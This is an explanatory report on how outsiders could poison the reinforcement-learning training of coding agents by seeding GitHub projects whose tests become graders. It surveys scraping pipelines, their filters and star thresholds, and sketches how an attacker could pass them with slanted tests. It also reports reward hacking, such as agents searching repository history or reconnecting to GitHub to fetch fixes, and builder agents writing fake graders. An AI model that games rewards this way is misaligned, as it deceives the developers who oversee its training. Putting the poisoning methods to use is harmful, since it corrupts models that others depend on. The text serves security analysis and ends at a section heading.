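# Poisoning the training of coding agents through public code repositories and shared environments

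## What is a training environment, and what does poisoning one mean?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can open files, run commands, edit a program and check the result without a person directing each step. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides such an agent into the trained model, which takes in text and returns text, and the harness, ordinary code that runs the model's commands and passes the output back to it. Training changes the model but not the harness.

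Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. This requires a great many tasks. Specialist firms sell them, mostly for $200 to $2,000 each, according to people in the industry whom Barber and Denain interviewed for an article published by the research group Epoch AI. Developers also run programs that turn public software projects into training tasks, because these projects contain many real bugs with known fixes and are free to anyone. Strangers wrote these projects, and a stranger might conceivably write one to change what the trained model does.

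### From a bug report to a reward

Many of these projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A repository is a project's folder along with the history of every file in it. An issue is a reported problem, question or suggestion that anyone can open on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the proposer usually edits a separate copy of the code and then opens the request. Other people comment on it line by line while automated checks run. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the project.

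Those automated checks include unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and compares its output with the expected output. Suppose a library for handling dates crashes on 29 February. A user opens an issue, and a volunteer sends a pull request that repairs the code and adds a test of that date. The test is called a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The volunteer's repair is called the gold patch, or reference solution.

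In a training task built from these pieces, the old code is the starting point, the issue is the instruction, and the volunteer's test can serve as the grader, the program that decides the reward. The agent also needs somewhere to work, usually a container. This is a sealed bundle of an operating system, the project's files and the other software the project relies on, which a developer can start, discard and start again in identical condition. An environment consists of the task, the workplace and the grader. Usage varies, and Barber and Denain call the boundary between "environment" and "task" fuzzy, but add that a coding environment commonly contains just one task.

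*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) defines a rollout as one complete attempt by the agent, from reading the issue to submitting a patch. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of how it trained one of its models, each rollout starts a container with the repository inside, the agent works until it has a patch, and the tests return a reward with two possible values. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the patch passes all the fail-to-pass tests and all the tests that passed before the patch and should still pass, and 0 otherwise. The method then adjusts this reward for how the attempt ended.

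A patch that passes nine out of ten tests therefore gets the same reward as an empty one. The basic rule also gives the same reward to every patch that passes all the tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about this, noting that many solutions pass the unit tests and some are better engineering than others.

### Paying for answers instead of writing them

The older way to train a model is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to reproduce worked examples. Often a stronger "teacher" model supplies the examples. Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, generated more than 200,000 recorded attempts this way for a smaller model to copy. An attacker who slips in a bad example therefore writes, word for word, the behaviour that the model is trained to copy.

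In reinforcement learning, the model produces every attempt itself. Whoever writes the task sets only the conditions under which an answer is rewarded. The volunteer who fixed the date library is like an examiner who sets a question and a marking scheme but is not present when the student answers.

An attacker who writes a task cannot dictate outlandish behaviour, because a behaviour earns no reward unless the model tries it. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score (the arithmetic comes later). But the attacker also doesn't need to include any example of a model misbehaving. A reviewer therefore has to work out from the tests which behaviour they would reward, which seems harder than spotting a bad answer among worked examples.

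Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker on reinforcement learning has no prompt-and-response pairs to corrupt and must work through the prompts or the rewards. Their own attack altered only prompts. The division between prompts and rewards is less clear in scraped tasks, which programs build from public projects. The developer decides that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, but the tests come from the repository, so whoever wrote them partly determines the reward.

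### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. An environment counts as training data, but of an unusual kind, because it includes its own method of scoring the model's work. Since the definition requires an adversary, a badly written test that teaches a model something silly is a defect rather than poisoning, however much damage it does.

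A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) treats poisoning as the general term and backdooring as this special case. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor formally. If the trigger occurs anywhere in what the agent currently sees, the agent picks its actions according to a malicious policy; otherwise it follows its normal one. The paper measures the share of tasks the agent completes and the share in which it performs the malicious action. The attack counts as stealthy when both are high, because users have no reason to inspect an agent that still does its job.

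A trigger can be a feature of the surrounding code rather than an odd word. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, open their report with an invented scenario in which a coding agent adds exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code looks American. A trigger can also make a behaviour more likely without switching it fully on or off. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a measurable rise in the probability of certain outputs above the baseline, which occurs only under the activating condition.

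An untriggered shift changes what the model tends to do everywhere, not just under a particular condition. The model might favour one software package over its rivals, or skip a safety check slightly more often. Banerjee and Aarne consider the ideological version, a model with a steady political slant, the least worrying kind of subversion, since standard evaluations should find it fairly easily. That argument applies only partly to code, because evaluators find the slants they think to test for, and they may not think to test for a mild preference among several acceptable ways of writing a function.

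Untriggered shifts also seem to happen without an attacker. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about code that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly held back in 60.5% of cases by default, 36.5% when told to edit, and 88.5% when told to reproduce the bug first and offered doing nothing as an acceptable outcome. So the model was able to hold back, but often edited out of habit. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from reinforcement learning dominated by tasks that require a change. They did not train a model to check this, but if they are right, a pattern shared by many training tasks became a general disposition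 without anyone choosing it.

A backdoor requires more of the attacker than an untriggered shift does, because someone has to put the trigger in the finished model's input. NIST makes a related point about older, predictive AI, where backdoor attacks stand out in the literature because they require control of both the training inputs and the inputs the model receives later.

### Four different problems

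Seeding means placing material in public so that someone else's pipeline will collect it for training. The concern here is that an outsider could seed a task so that training rewards a behaviour they chose. Three other problems involve the same repositories and are often described in the same words.

| Problem | Needs an attacker? | Where it acts | Does the model itself change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
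| Seeding a training task | Yes | The reward during training | Yes |
| Reward hacking | No | The reward during training or a test | Yes, if training rewards it |
| Text that misleads an agent in use | Yes | What the agent reads on the job | No |
| Code that attacks training machines | Yes | The developer's computers | Not necessarily |

Reward hacking is when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, which NIST describes as settling on unintended solutions that earn high rewards. Gui gave frontier models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment that Gui had cleaned of leaked answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, in the repository's history or elsewhere on the disk. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers. If so, careless environment builders accidentally produced the kind of effect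 that a seeder would want. But seeding requires different detection methods, because in a seeded task the model may do exactly what the tests require, with no cheating for a monitor to catch.

The terms are most confusing when applied to agents already in use. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Payload* (2026) both use "repository poisoning" to mean hidden malicious content that misleads a working agent when it opens a project. Yang and colleagues built 384 such repositories and tested them on 12 models; their automated method succeeded more than 60% of the time. That result is serious, but it concerns indirect prompt injection, the usual name for misleading an agent through text it reads, rather than the poisoning of training. Indirect prompt injection works because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It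 doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the agent behaves as it did before once the repository is removed.

A training environment can also contain ordinary malicious code. Running a stranger's tests means running their code, which could try to break out of its container, steal data or damage the machine. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI to conventional cybersecurity. Good isolation helps a great deal against these attacks, but it doesn't stop a test from rewarding the wrong behaviour, because such a test runs exactly as the developer expects.

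Some published attacks fit more than one of these categories. Boisvert and colleagues use "environment poisoning" for planting malicious text where a teacher agent will read it while recording demonstrations. The text misleads the teacher through prompt injection, and the demonstrations then poison a student model trained to copy them. The student learns by imitation, so the attack doesn't involve a reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the reinforcement learning data or the reward function. The attacker poisons an earlier stage of training, and harmless reinforcement learning can then strengthen the backdoor.

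### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is someone who can do only what any member of the public can. Four kinds of outsider matter here, and they differ mainly in how much they can write and who first looks at what they write.

The owner of a new project controls everything in it, and can write the code, open the issue, propose the fix, add the tests and merge it all without anyone else's review. But a new project lacks the users, history and stars (GitHub's public bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) that would give it standing.

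An established project already has a reputation, but strangers cannot write to its repository directly. They can freely open issues and propose pull requests, but people with write access decide which pull requests to merge. A successful contributor may get one change and its tests into a well-regarded repository.

Someone who steals a maintainer's account can skip that review, or part of it if the project uses GitHub's option to require a second person's approval before a merge. Account theft stretches the definition because it isn't something any member of the public may do. It still belongs here because the stolen account is the project's and gives no access to the AI developer's systems.

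The last kind uploads to an environment hub, a public registry where people publish ready-made environments for others to train on. The company Prime Intellect runs one. The uploader writes the grader directly, instead of relying on someone else's pipeline to turn a project's tests into one, but a developer still has to choose that environment.

None of the four has access to the developer's own code, reward settings or staff. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, fictional spies steal engineers' credentials and study the company's data filters from the inside before flooding public repositories with material that will get through. An outsider would have to do this without studying the filters from the inside. They would still have some information to work from, since developers publish a good deal; NVIDIA, for example, has released most of the environments from the main reinforcement learning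 stage of Nemotron 3 Super. But an outsider ordinarily cannot tell whether a pipeline picked up the task or how often the model attempted it, and would have to wait for the finished model to see whether anything had changed.

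## How does a GitHub pull request become a training task?

An outsider who puts a pull request on GitHub can only wait for somebody's program to collect it. Several developers have published how their programs choose pull requests, three of them in enough detail to follow one from start to finish. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these pipelines, which Alibaba's Qwen team uses for its own models. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline run by the cloud company Nebius, which gives the resulting tasks away. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, which comes from an academic group in Shanghai and handles only the programming language Python.

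All three take roughly the same steps. A program collects pull requests, matches them to issues, and separates each repair from its tests. A language model agent, called a builder agent, then installs the software needed to run the old project in a container. The pipeline runs the tests with and without the gold patch, and language models look for defective tasks. Finally, trial attempts show which tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful.

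| | SWE-Universe | SWE-rebench V2 | OpenSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Described by | Chen and colleagues | Badertdinov and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
| Pull requests | 33.3 million, narrowed to about 1 million | 29.5 million, narrowed to about 584,000 | About 572,000 sent for building |
| Finished environments | 807,693 | 32,079, plus over 120,000 tasks without ready-built containers | 45,320 |
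| Repositories | 52,960 | 3,617 | About 12,800 |
| The builder agent works on | Each pull request | Each repository, once | Each pull request |
| What decides the reward | A script by the builder agent, which runs the project's tests or new ones | The project's own tests | A script by the builder agent, which runs the project's tests or new ones |
| Main quality checks | Detector of fake graders, quality judge | Three judges of clarity, three identical test runs | Legitimacy check, selection by difficulty |

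On average, one repository supplies about 15 tasks in SWE-Universe, 9 in SWE-rebench V2 and 3 to 4 in OpenSWE. A single accepted repository may therefore contribute several tasks.

### Finding pull requests and matching them to issues

Of the 29.5 million pull requests that Badertdinov and colleagues collected, 8.6 million came with tests, and about 806,000 of those also had a linked issue. The program links a pull request to an issue when the pull request's title or description refers to resolving the issue. Limits on the repositories, mainly a minimum number of stars and closed issues, left 583,809. The pipeline also requires permissive licences and pull requests that a maintainer has merged.

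The volunteer's fix to the date library would probably pass these filters, because it came with a test and mentioned the crash report. An equally good fix that didn't mention the report would be excluded. To recover some of these, Badertdinov and colleagues took pull requests without issues from the repositories they already had running, and had a language model write a task description from each pull request's text and patch. Descriptions written this way can reveal the solution. The team had a model judge 509 of them, and it flagged 23% as revealing some implementation detail and 2.4% as revealing the solution outright. They offer these tasks, which number more than 120,000, as a larger but less reliable set. Chen and colleagues also made 90,571 of their tasks from pull requests without issues, using the title and description as the instruction.

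The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the video company Kuaishou, explains that issues are often vague or don't match the change that was finally merged. The team therefore has a model write a new description even when there is an issue, taking the problem mainly from the gold patch and the requirements mainly from the tests. This makes sense for honest projects, because the agent learns what the tests will check. But it also means that whoever wrote the tests shapes both the instruction and the reward, so a reviewer who compared the two would find that they agree.

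### Separating the repair from the tests

The volunteer's pull request contains both the repair and the test, and the agent should start with neither. SWE-rebench V2 treats any file with "test" or "e2e" (end-to-end) in its name as a test and every other file as part of the repair. Some programming languages allow tests inside ordinary source files, so a language model later flags tasks where this has happened. SWE-Universe uses a language model to separate the tests from the repair and discards any pull request in which the model finds no tests.

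OpenSWE has no such rule. Its four filters require at least five stars, a project written mainly in Python, a linked issue and some change outside the test files. If the project's tests don't cover the problem, the agent that writes the grading script can add its own. The builder agent in SWE-Universe may also write a new test when there is no simple way to run the existing ones.

This affects how much control an outsider has over the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, the tests in the repository determine the reward directly. In the other two, a model reads those tests and may replace or add to them, so an outsider who wanted to reward something unusual could not be sure that the final tests would still reward it.

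### Getting a stranger's project to run

To install an unfamiliar project, the builder agent has to find the right version of the language, the missing libraries and the command that starts the tests, mostly by trial and error. In SWE-rebench V2, it tries an installation, reads the errors and tries again, for about 25 turns per repository. It does this once, on the code for the repository's most recent task, and the pipeline reuses the installation recipe for all the repository's other tasks.

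The model calls cost about nine cents per repository, or roughly $1,900 in all, and building the containers took 26,400 hours of machine time. The process succeeded for only about one repository in five. More attempts would help. In a trial on 103 projects, the best configuration succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten.

Chen and colleagues start a separate builder agent for each pull request, on its own virtual machine, and give it up to 100 turns. The agent can switch the project between its broken and repaired states to test its work. The Qwen team trained a model to build these environments. On 320 test cases, it built a valid environment 78.44% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.81%. In full production, its success rate was 75.9%.

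OpenSWE divides the work among four agents. One reads the project's introductory file, contributor guide and configuration for hints about installation. Another writes the recipe for the container, a third writes the grading script, and a fourth studies the results and sends back corrections. With 64 machines running for about two weeks, construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per finished environment. Twenty dollars is a tenth or less of what specialist firms mostly charge for a task, so scraping looks cheap. (The comparison flatters scraping somewhat, since many of the finished environments turn out to be poor training material.)

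The builder also has to hide the fix, which may be in the repository's history. The pipeline in *OriGent* (2026), which applies the same recipe to 150 repositories of hardware designs, deletes the history and starts a new one from the old version of the code. KwaiKAT removes the history too. An agent with internet access may still be able to get the fix online. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that tried, in the later stages of reinforcement learning, to reconnect projects to GitHub and download the fix. The Qwen team then blocked commands that combined a repository link with a network tool, and reports that this effectively ended the cheating in the attempts it inspected by hand.

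### Running the tests before and after the repair

Badertdinov and colleagues add the new tests to the old code and run the project's entire test suite. Then they add the repair and run the suite again. They keep a task only if at least one test fails in the first run and passes in the second. They also run each candidate three times and drop it if any result differs between repeats, because a test that passes at random would give random rewards.

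SWE-Universe uses a simpler signal, the exit code, which is the number a program returns when it finishes. Zero conventionally means success. The grading script must return a nonzero code on the broken code and zero on the repaired code. If it doesn't, the agent has to write another script. This feedback raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on held-out pull requests. Chen and colleagues chose exit codes because they work the same way in every programming language.

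The KwaiKAT team rejects exit codes for this purpose because a command can finish successfully without having run the intended tests. Its pipeline instead reads the testing software's own report, and accepts an environment only if the report covers more than 90% of the expected tests and repeated runs give the same results. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also reads a standard report, and requires that the gold patch not break any test that passed before. KwaiKAT's objection seems right to me, but only where nothing else confirms that the tests ran, and SWE-Universe checks that separately.

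A strict rule can discard nearly all candidates. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) required that at least one test improve and none get worse. Of the 102,582 pairs of before-and-after versions it ran, it kept 2,308, or about 2%. SWE-rebench V2 started with 583,809 candidates and found a working fail-to-pass test for 41,349, or 7%, and OpenSWE kept 8% of the pull requests it tried to build. SWE-Universe's 75.9% is much higher. Its builder gets many more turns and is allowed to write its own tests, which probably explains much of the difference, but its standard of success is also looser.

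Even the strictest version of this check shows only that the tests distinguish the old code from the repaired code, not that they measure the behavior requested in the issue. Someone who writes a repair and its tests together will easily pass it, since the tests already work with that repair.

### Graders that never run the code

The builder agent can also satisfy the before-and-after rule without testing whether the code works. If it can't get the date library to run, it could write a script that only searches the source file for the volunteer's new line. That script fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, as the rule requires. In training, it would reward a patch that contained the right text even if the library still crashed, and it would reject a correct repair written differently.

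Chen and colleagues built their detector to catch these fake graders. A language model checks the grading script for signs that it searches the text of the code instead of running it. If the detector flags the script, the attempt counts as a failure and the builder has to try again. It rejected one script that looked for certain code structures in a Scala project. It accepts scripts that run the project's own tests, as well as scripts with new tests that run the code.

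Fake graders were fairly common. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a script that told the two versions apart in 85.62% of the 320 test cases, but in only 75.62% without faking it. The figures were 85% and 77.81% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 82.5% and 78.44% for the Qwen team's own builder. The detector decided which scripts were fake, so any fake it missed would count as genuine. In production, the same Qwen model both builds the graders and detects fakes, and it may well miss as a detector the mistakes it made as a builder.

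OpenSWE's legitimacy check has a similar purpose. After a task passes the before-and-after rule, the fourth agent reads the logs and the script to confirm that the success is real. It looks for hardcoded exit codes and other ways of skipping the tests. A task enters the collection only if it passes both the rule and the agent's review.

Both checks are designed to catch a builder who cuts corners. A hostile author's tests would run the code like any other tests, and Chen and colleagues' detector accepts the kind of script that would run them.

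### Unclear issues and mismatched tests

Other checks apply to the task itself. SWE-rebench V2 uses three language models to assess each issue and keeps the task only if all three classify the issue as one a programmer could work from. This step removed about 8,300 of the 41,349 tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues tested their judging prompts on 1,699 issues that people had already graded. When the prompt they chose flagged an issue as unclear, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 10% of the unclear issues. They don't state explicitly how to read these figures, but only this reading fits the overall accuracy they report. They preferred a prompt that rarely flagged clear issues. Requiring three judges to agree that an issue is clear should catch more unclear issues than using one judge, but many probably remain.

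They also had seven models attempt 300 of the tasks and examined why the attempts failed. Some tests required names that the issue never mentioned. Other tasks depended on web pages that the agent might not be able to open. A language model now labels each task with problems of this kind, and the labels seem to identify real problems. Given three tries, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks and 6% of a sample of flagged ones. Trainers can then decide whether to leave out the flagged tasks. The pipeline also has a separate safety scan, which checks for things like leaked passwords.

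In SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues use an agent to judge the quality of environments. It examines the description, the container, the test scripts and sometimes the gold patch to find ambiguous descriptions, containers that don't fit the task, and tests that don't match the description. It reached 78.72% accuracy against human labels. If the whole collection resembled the labelled sample, the agent would misjudge about 170,000 of the 807,693 environments.

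This check is the most likely of any in the three pipelines to catch a seeded task, because it compares what the tests reward with the task's instructions. Its accuracy on ordinary defects is weak evidence of how well it would catch a task whose author had carefully made the tests match the instructions.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Developers usually have the model try the tasks before training and remove those that it always or never solves. Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt every OpenSWE task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks that it solved once or twice. They particularly wanted to remove two kinds of bad task. In an example of the first, the issue names the file and the text to change. In an example of the second, the issue calls for a check of a full identifier, but the first seven characters are enough to pass the test.

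This sorting cost another $576,000, bringing the project's total to about $1.47 million, and left about 13,000 recorded attempts from roughly 9,000 environments. Fu and colleagues then trained their own models to imitate those attempts, which showed that the tasks are useful for imitation learning. They did not test the tasks with reinforcement learning.

The retailer JD.com gives an exact formula in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). Its team has the model attempt each task ten times and calls the share of successes p. The team drops tasks with p = 1 and draws the others, within each subject area, in proportion to the weight

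w = exp(−½ × ((p − μ) / 0.15)²)

where μ is the target success rate, which falls from 0.8 at the start of training to 0.2 at the end. At the start, a task that the model solves eight times in ten has a weight of 1. One that it solves half the time has a weight of about 0.14, and one that it solves twice in ten has a weight of about 0.0003. By the end, the easy and hard tasks have changed places.

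The formula does not depend on what a task teaches. A seeded task with a middling success rate would come up as often as a legitimate one from the same subject area. An outsider who made the task too hard or too easy would waste the effort.

### Which developers train on these tasks

Chen and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then Alibaba's flagship model. After that, it scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real GitHub issues. In a smaller experiment, reinforcement learning on these environments raised another Qwen model's score on a multilingual version of the test from about 32% to 42%. They also collected 500,000 successful attempts and trained a model on them, so the same repository can influence models through imitation as well as rewards.

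Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on tasks the Qwen team scraped and on open collections, including the first version of SWE-rebench. A task can therefore reach a company that never collected the repository it came from. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also describes about 800,000 tasks that the team made by putting new bugs into projects from open collections. The team used the projects' existing tests to decide which bugs to keep, so a test may be used to check repairs to bugs its author never saw.

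MiniMax, another Chinese developer, collects merged pull requests in more than ten languages for its M2 models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the reward depends on the type of change. A bug fix must pass the fail-to-pass tests without breaking others, a new feature must pass the tests that came with it, and a performance improvement must produce a stable, measurable difference. MiniMax also uses some bug fixes to create tasks in which the agent writes the fail-to-pass test itself. JD.com mines GitHub in 12 languages and includes coding-agent tasks in the reinforcement learning of JoyAI-LLM Flash.

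Three more developers report the same practice. DeepSeek searched millions of pairs of issues and pull requests and built tens of thousands of environments. It lists 24,667 coding-agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments built from thousands of repositories. KwaiKAT has more than 100,000 environments.

These are all Chinese developers that publish technical reports about their models, and their practices are weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Published reports also don't always reveal much. Chen and colleagues complain that DeepSeek and others built large collections without disclosing the technical details.

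## What can an outsider write into that process, and which filters stand in the way?

The issue, fix, tests and installation instructions in a scraped task all come from the project. An attacker who wants to change which behavior training rewards has to write at least one of these, and some would be far more useful than others.

| Input | Who can write it | What reads it | Effect on the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
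| Issue text | Anyone with a GitHub account | Clarity judges, then the model in training | Indirect: shapes what the model tries |
| Pull request description | Whoever proposes the change | The program that matches pull requests to issues, and sometimes the model in training | Indirect: ties the tests to an instruction, or becomes the instruction |
| Tests | Whoever proposes the change, if a maintainer merges it | The builder agent and the grader | Direct, unless the builder agent replaces them |
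| Gold patch | Whoever proposes the change, if a maintainer merges it | The before-and-after check | Decides which tests count as fail-to-pass |
| README and build files | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they merge | The builder agent | Indirect: shapes the commands that run the tests |
| Test output | Mostly whoever wrote the tests | The program that counts passes and failures | Can affect how that program reads a result |
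| Dependencies | The publishers of other software packages | The installer, then the running tests | Indirect: the tests run this code too |

### What each input can do

An issue serves as the model's instruction, so it can suggest a way of solving the problem, though it cannot earn a reward by itself. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* considers a contributor who steers an agent toward a known type of security weakness by adding guidance to an issue. The resulting patch can pass every test and still be insecure. In training, that patch and a secure one would both earn the full reward, so rewarding test results would not favor the insecure approach. The person who opened the issue would also have to wait for someone to fix it in a pull request with tests.

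GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but a program that collects an issue's raw text receives them. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for instructions hidden this way. About 3.4% of the items contained hidden text, most of it harmless. Only 43, or one in 3.3 million, contained an attack on someone else's agent, and more than half of those targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated checks. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small model followed 19% of them. After the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed any.

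A pipeline could also easily remove the hidden instructions, but that would not stop a seeded task, whose issue can be visible and polite. The low count is weak evidence that seeding is rare, because Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden instructions to agents, not for slanted tests. They also found that much of the hidden text came from templates, the standard forms that a project gives people who report problems, so a project's owner can put text into issues that other people open. Without checking for templates, they would have blamed the wrong author for 60% of the findings that their classifiers had confirmed.

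The pull request description links the tests to an issue. In pipelines that accept pull requests without issues, it takes the issue's place, so nobody else needs to have reported a problem.

The tests affect the reward most directly. The gold patch has a less obvious effect: the model in training never sees it, but it determines which tests count as fail-to-pass. The patch can also influence the instruction. Badertdinov and colleagues use a model to list and briefly describe the functions and classes in the patch that the tests use, and trainers can add this list to the task as hints. The hints are fair to the model in training when legitimate tests require a name that the issue never mentioned, but they would also reveal any requirement that an attacker had put in the tests.

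Outsiders can write into the process through test output, which is easy to overlook as an input. In SWE-rebench V2, a language model reads the raw output of a successful test run and writes a parser, a short program that turns such output into a list of passes and failures. The pipeline then reuses that parser for the repository's other tasks. Whoever wrote the tests controls much of what they print, so they supply text that the model uses to write part of the grader.

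Dependencies are packages that a project uses but other people publish. Changing one could change how the tests behave, although an attacker who controlled a popular package could do more immediate damage. A finished container preserves the versions its builder installed, but the larger SWE-rebench V2 collection comes without containers, so each trainer has to install the packages again. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that outside packages may change or disappear in the meantime.

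### Owning a project and contributing to one

The owner of a small project controls nearly everything listed in the table, so the issue, repair and tests will be consistent. The owner also wrote the older tests, which the model's patch usually has to pass as well.

When someone contributes to an established project, other people have written the older tests and most of the README and build files. If the maintainers accept one fix from that contributor, it would usually produce one task, while the repository's owner could produce a series of them.

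Maintainers are a real obstacle, but they review changes for the good of the project, checking whether the repair works and whether they are willing to maintain the new code. A test that demands slightly more than the issue asked for does them little harm, since the code they are merging already passes it. It would do harm later, if a trainer used it to score other people's repairs, which maintainers have no reason to consider. Reviewers would therefore probably catch malicious code more often than such a test.

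An attacker could also build a false reputation and then try to become a maintainer of an important project, a possibility mentioned in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024). This takes longer than starting a new repository, but it would give the attacker an owner's control over a project whose reputation other people had built.

### Star thresholds and the market for stars

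Most pipelines use popularity to exclude very small projects. OpenSWE requires at least five stars. SWE-rebench V2 requires 25 stars and 15 closed issues for common languages such as Python, Java and Go, but only 10 stars and one closed issue for rarer ones. JD.com's *JoyAI-LLM Flash* requires more than 10 stars and at least two merged pull requests. Chen and colleagues list no star threshold for SWE-Universe, the largest collection. They describe removing very large changes and changes without tests, and prioritizing pull requests with linked issues.

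The developers chose these thresholds for different reasons. Fu and colleagues treat stars as a sign of community validation. Badertdinov and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid using computing time on repositories that would yield few tasks. By that standard their filter worked well, since it kept about 20% of Python repositories but 82% of the candidate Python tasks. According to their breakdown, it removed no repositories for 11 of the rarer languages, including Scala, Kotlin and Swift.

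People can buy GitHub stars. He et al. searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run fake star campaigns, in which about 301,000 accounts took part. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign.

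Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so even the smaller batch is twice the highest threshold above. The detector would also miss most attempts to reach these thresholds, because it excludes any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. Someone who asked 30 friends to star a project would meet every star requirement and never appear in the data.

Fake stars carry a risk of exposure. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. But the names of the deleted repositories mostly suggested pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. About 84% of the campaign repositories were active for less than ten days. A small library that works, harms nobody and stays online for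 two years would give GitHub and its users much less reason to object. If a pipeline had already copied the project into a container, the task would remain after the repository was deleted.

Closed issues may be a somewhat better signal, since the repositories and accounts in these campaigns rarely had much activity in issues, pull requests or comments. The study describes such activity as considerably harder to fake. However, an owner can write, open and close 15 plausible issues on their own project without buying activity or having special access.

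### Merging, licences and clear issues

SWE-rebench V2 includes only merged pull requests. In an established project, a merge means that someone with authority accepted the change, but in a new project it may mean only that the owner clicked the merge button. The owner of a new project could also meet JD.com's requirement of two merged pull requests by merging two.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues list among their filters a requirement that a change was merged, though they may apply one without saying so. If they don't, a contributor could propose a change to a famous project, have it rejected and still see it become a task, with the project's stars counting in its favour. It seems worth checking whether any pipeline accepts unmerged changes, because doing so would remove the main advantage of using established projects.

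The licence filter protects the developer legally by selecting projects that let others reuse their code with few conditions. An owner can satisfy it by adding a standard text file. The linked-issue filter requires a reported problem, but the published descriptions don't require that someone else reported it.

The clarity filter checks whether a programmer could work from the issue. The judging prompt in SWE-rebench V2 includes the repair and the tests along with the issue, so a judge could in principle notice a test unrelated to the instruction. But the judge is asked to rate how well the issue defines the problem, so even one that rated clarity perfectly would pass an attacker's task if the issue were well written. JD.com also screens for clear descriptions and for the number of files changed, which favours the small, tidy contributions a careful attacker would make.

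These filters remove a lot of poor material, and an attacker who ignored them would waste the effort. But an attacker who read the published descriptions of the filters and spent a few months on a project could satisfy nearly all of them with working code, real fixes and clear writing, and confine the slant to a few of the tests.

### Why the original fix proves so little

All three pipelines described earlier check the grader by running it before and after the gold patch. This works well for detecting broken installations, but as a check on the author it has a basic weakness, which a little notation makes precise.

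The pipeline confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the author's patch (the gold patch) is applied. During training, the model writes its own patch and receives a reward if the tests pass with it applied. For the reward to be right, the tests should pass whenever the model's patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else, and fail otherwise. The pipeline has checked this only for the gold patch and for no patch at all, not for any other patch the model might write.

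An author who writes both g and T can always make them agree. Suppose the owner of the date library fixes the crash on 29 February and, in the same change, adopts a particular time-zone package. The new test checks for both the correct date and the package. The old code fails the test and the repaired code passes it on every run, so the pipeline accepts the task. A model that fixes the crash correctly without the package gets no reward.

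Running the whole test suite doesn't help much here, because the owner wrote the other tests too. Repeating the run three times, as SWE-rebench V2 does, catches tests that give random results. Trial attempts by other models run more patches through the tests, but a success shows only that some model found a patch the tests accept. If the issue or a hint mentions the package, a capable model will probably use it.

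The check would be much more informative if someone who had not seen the gold patch had written either the tests or another correct repair.

### Builder agents read what strangers write

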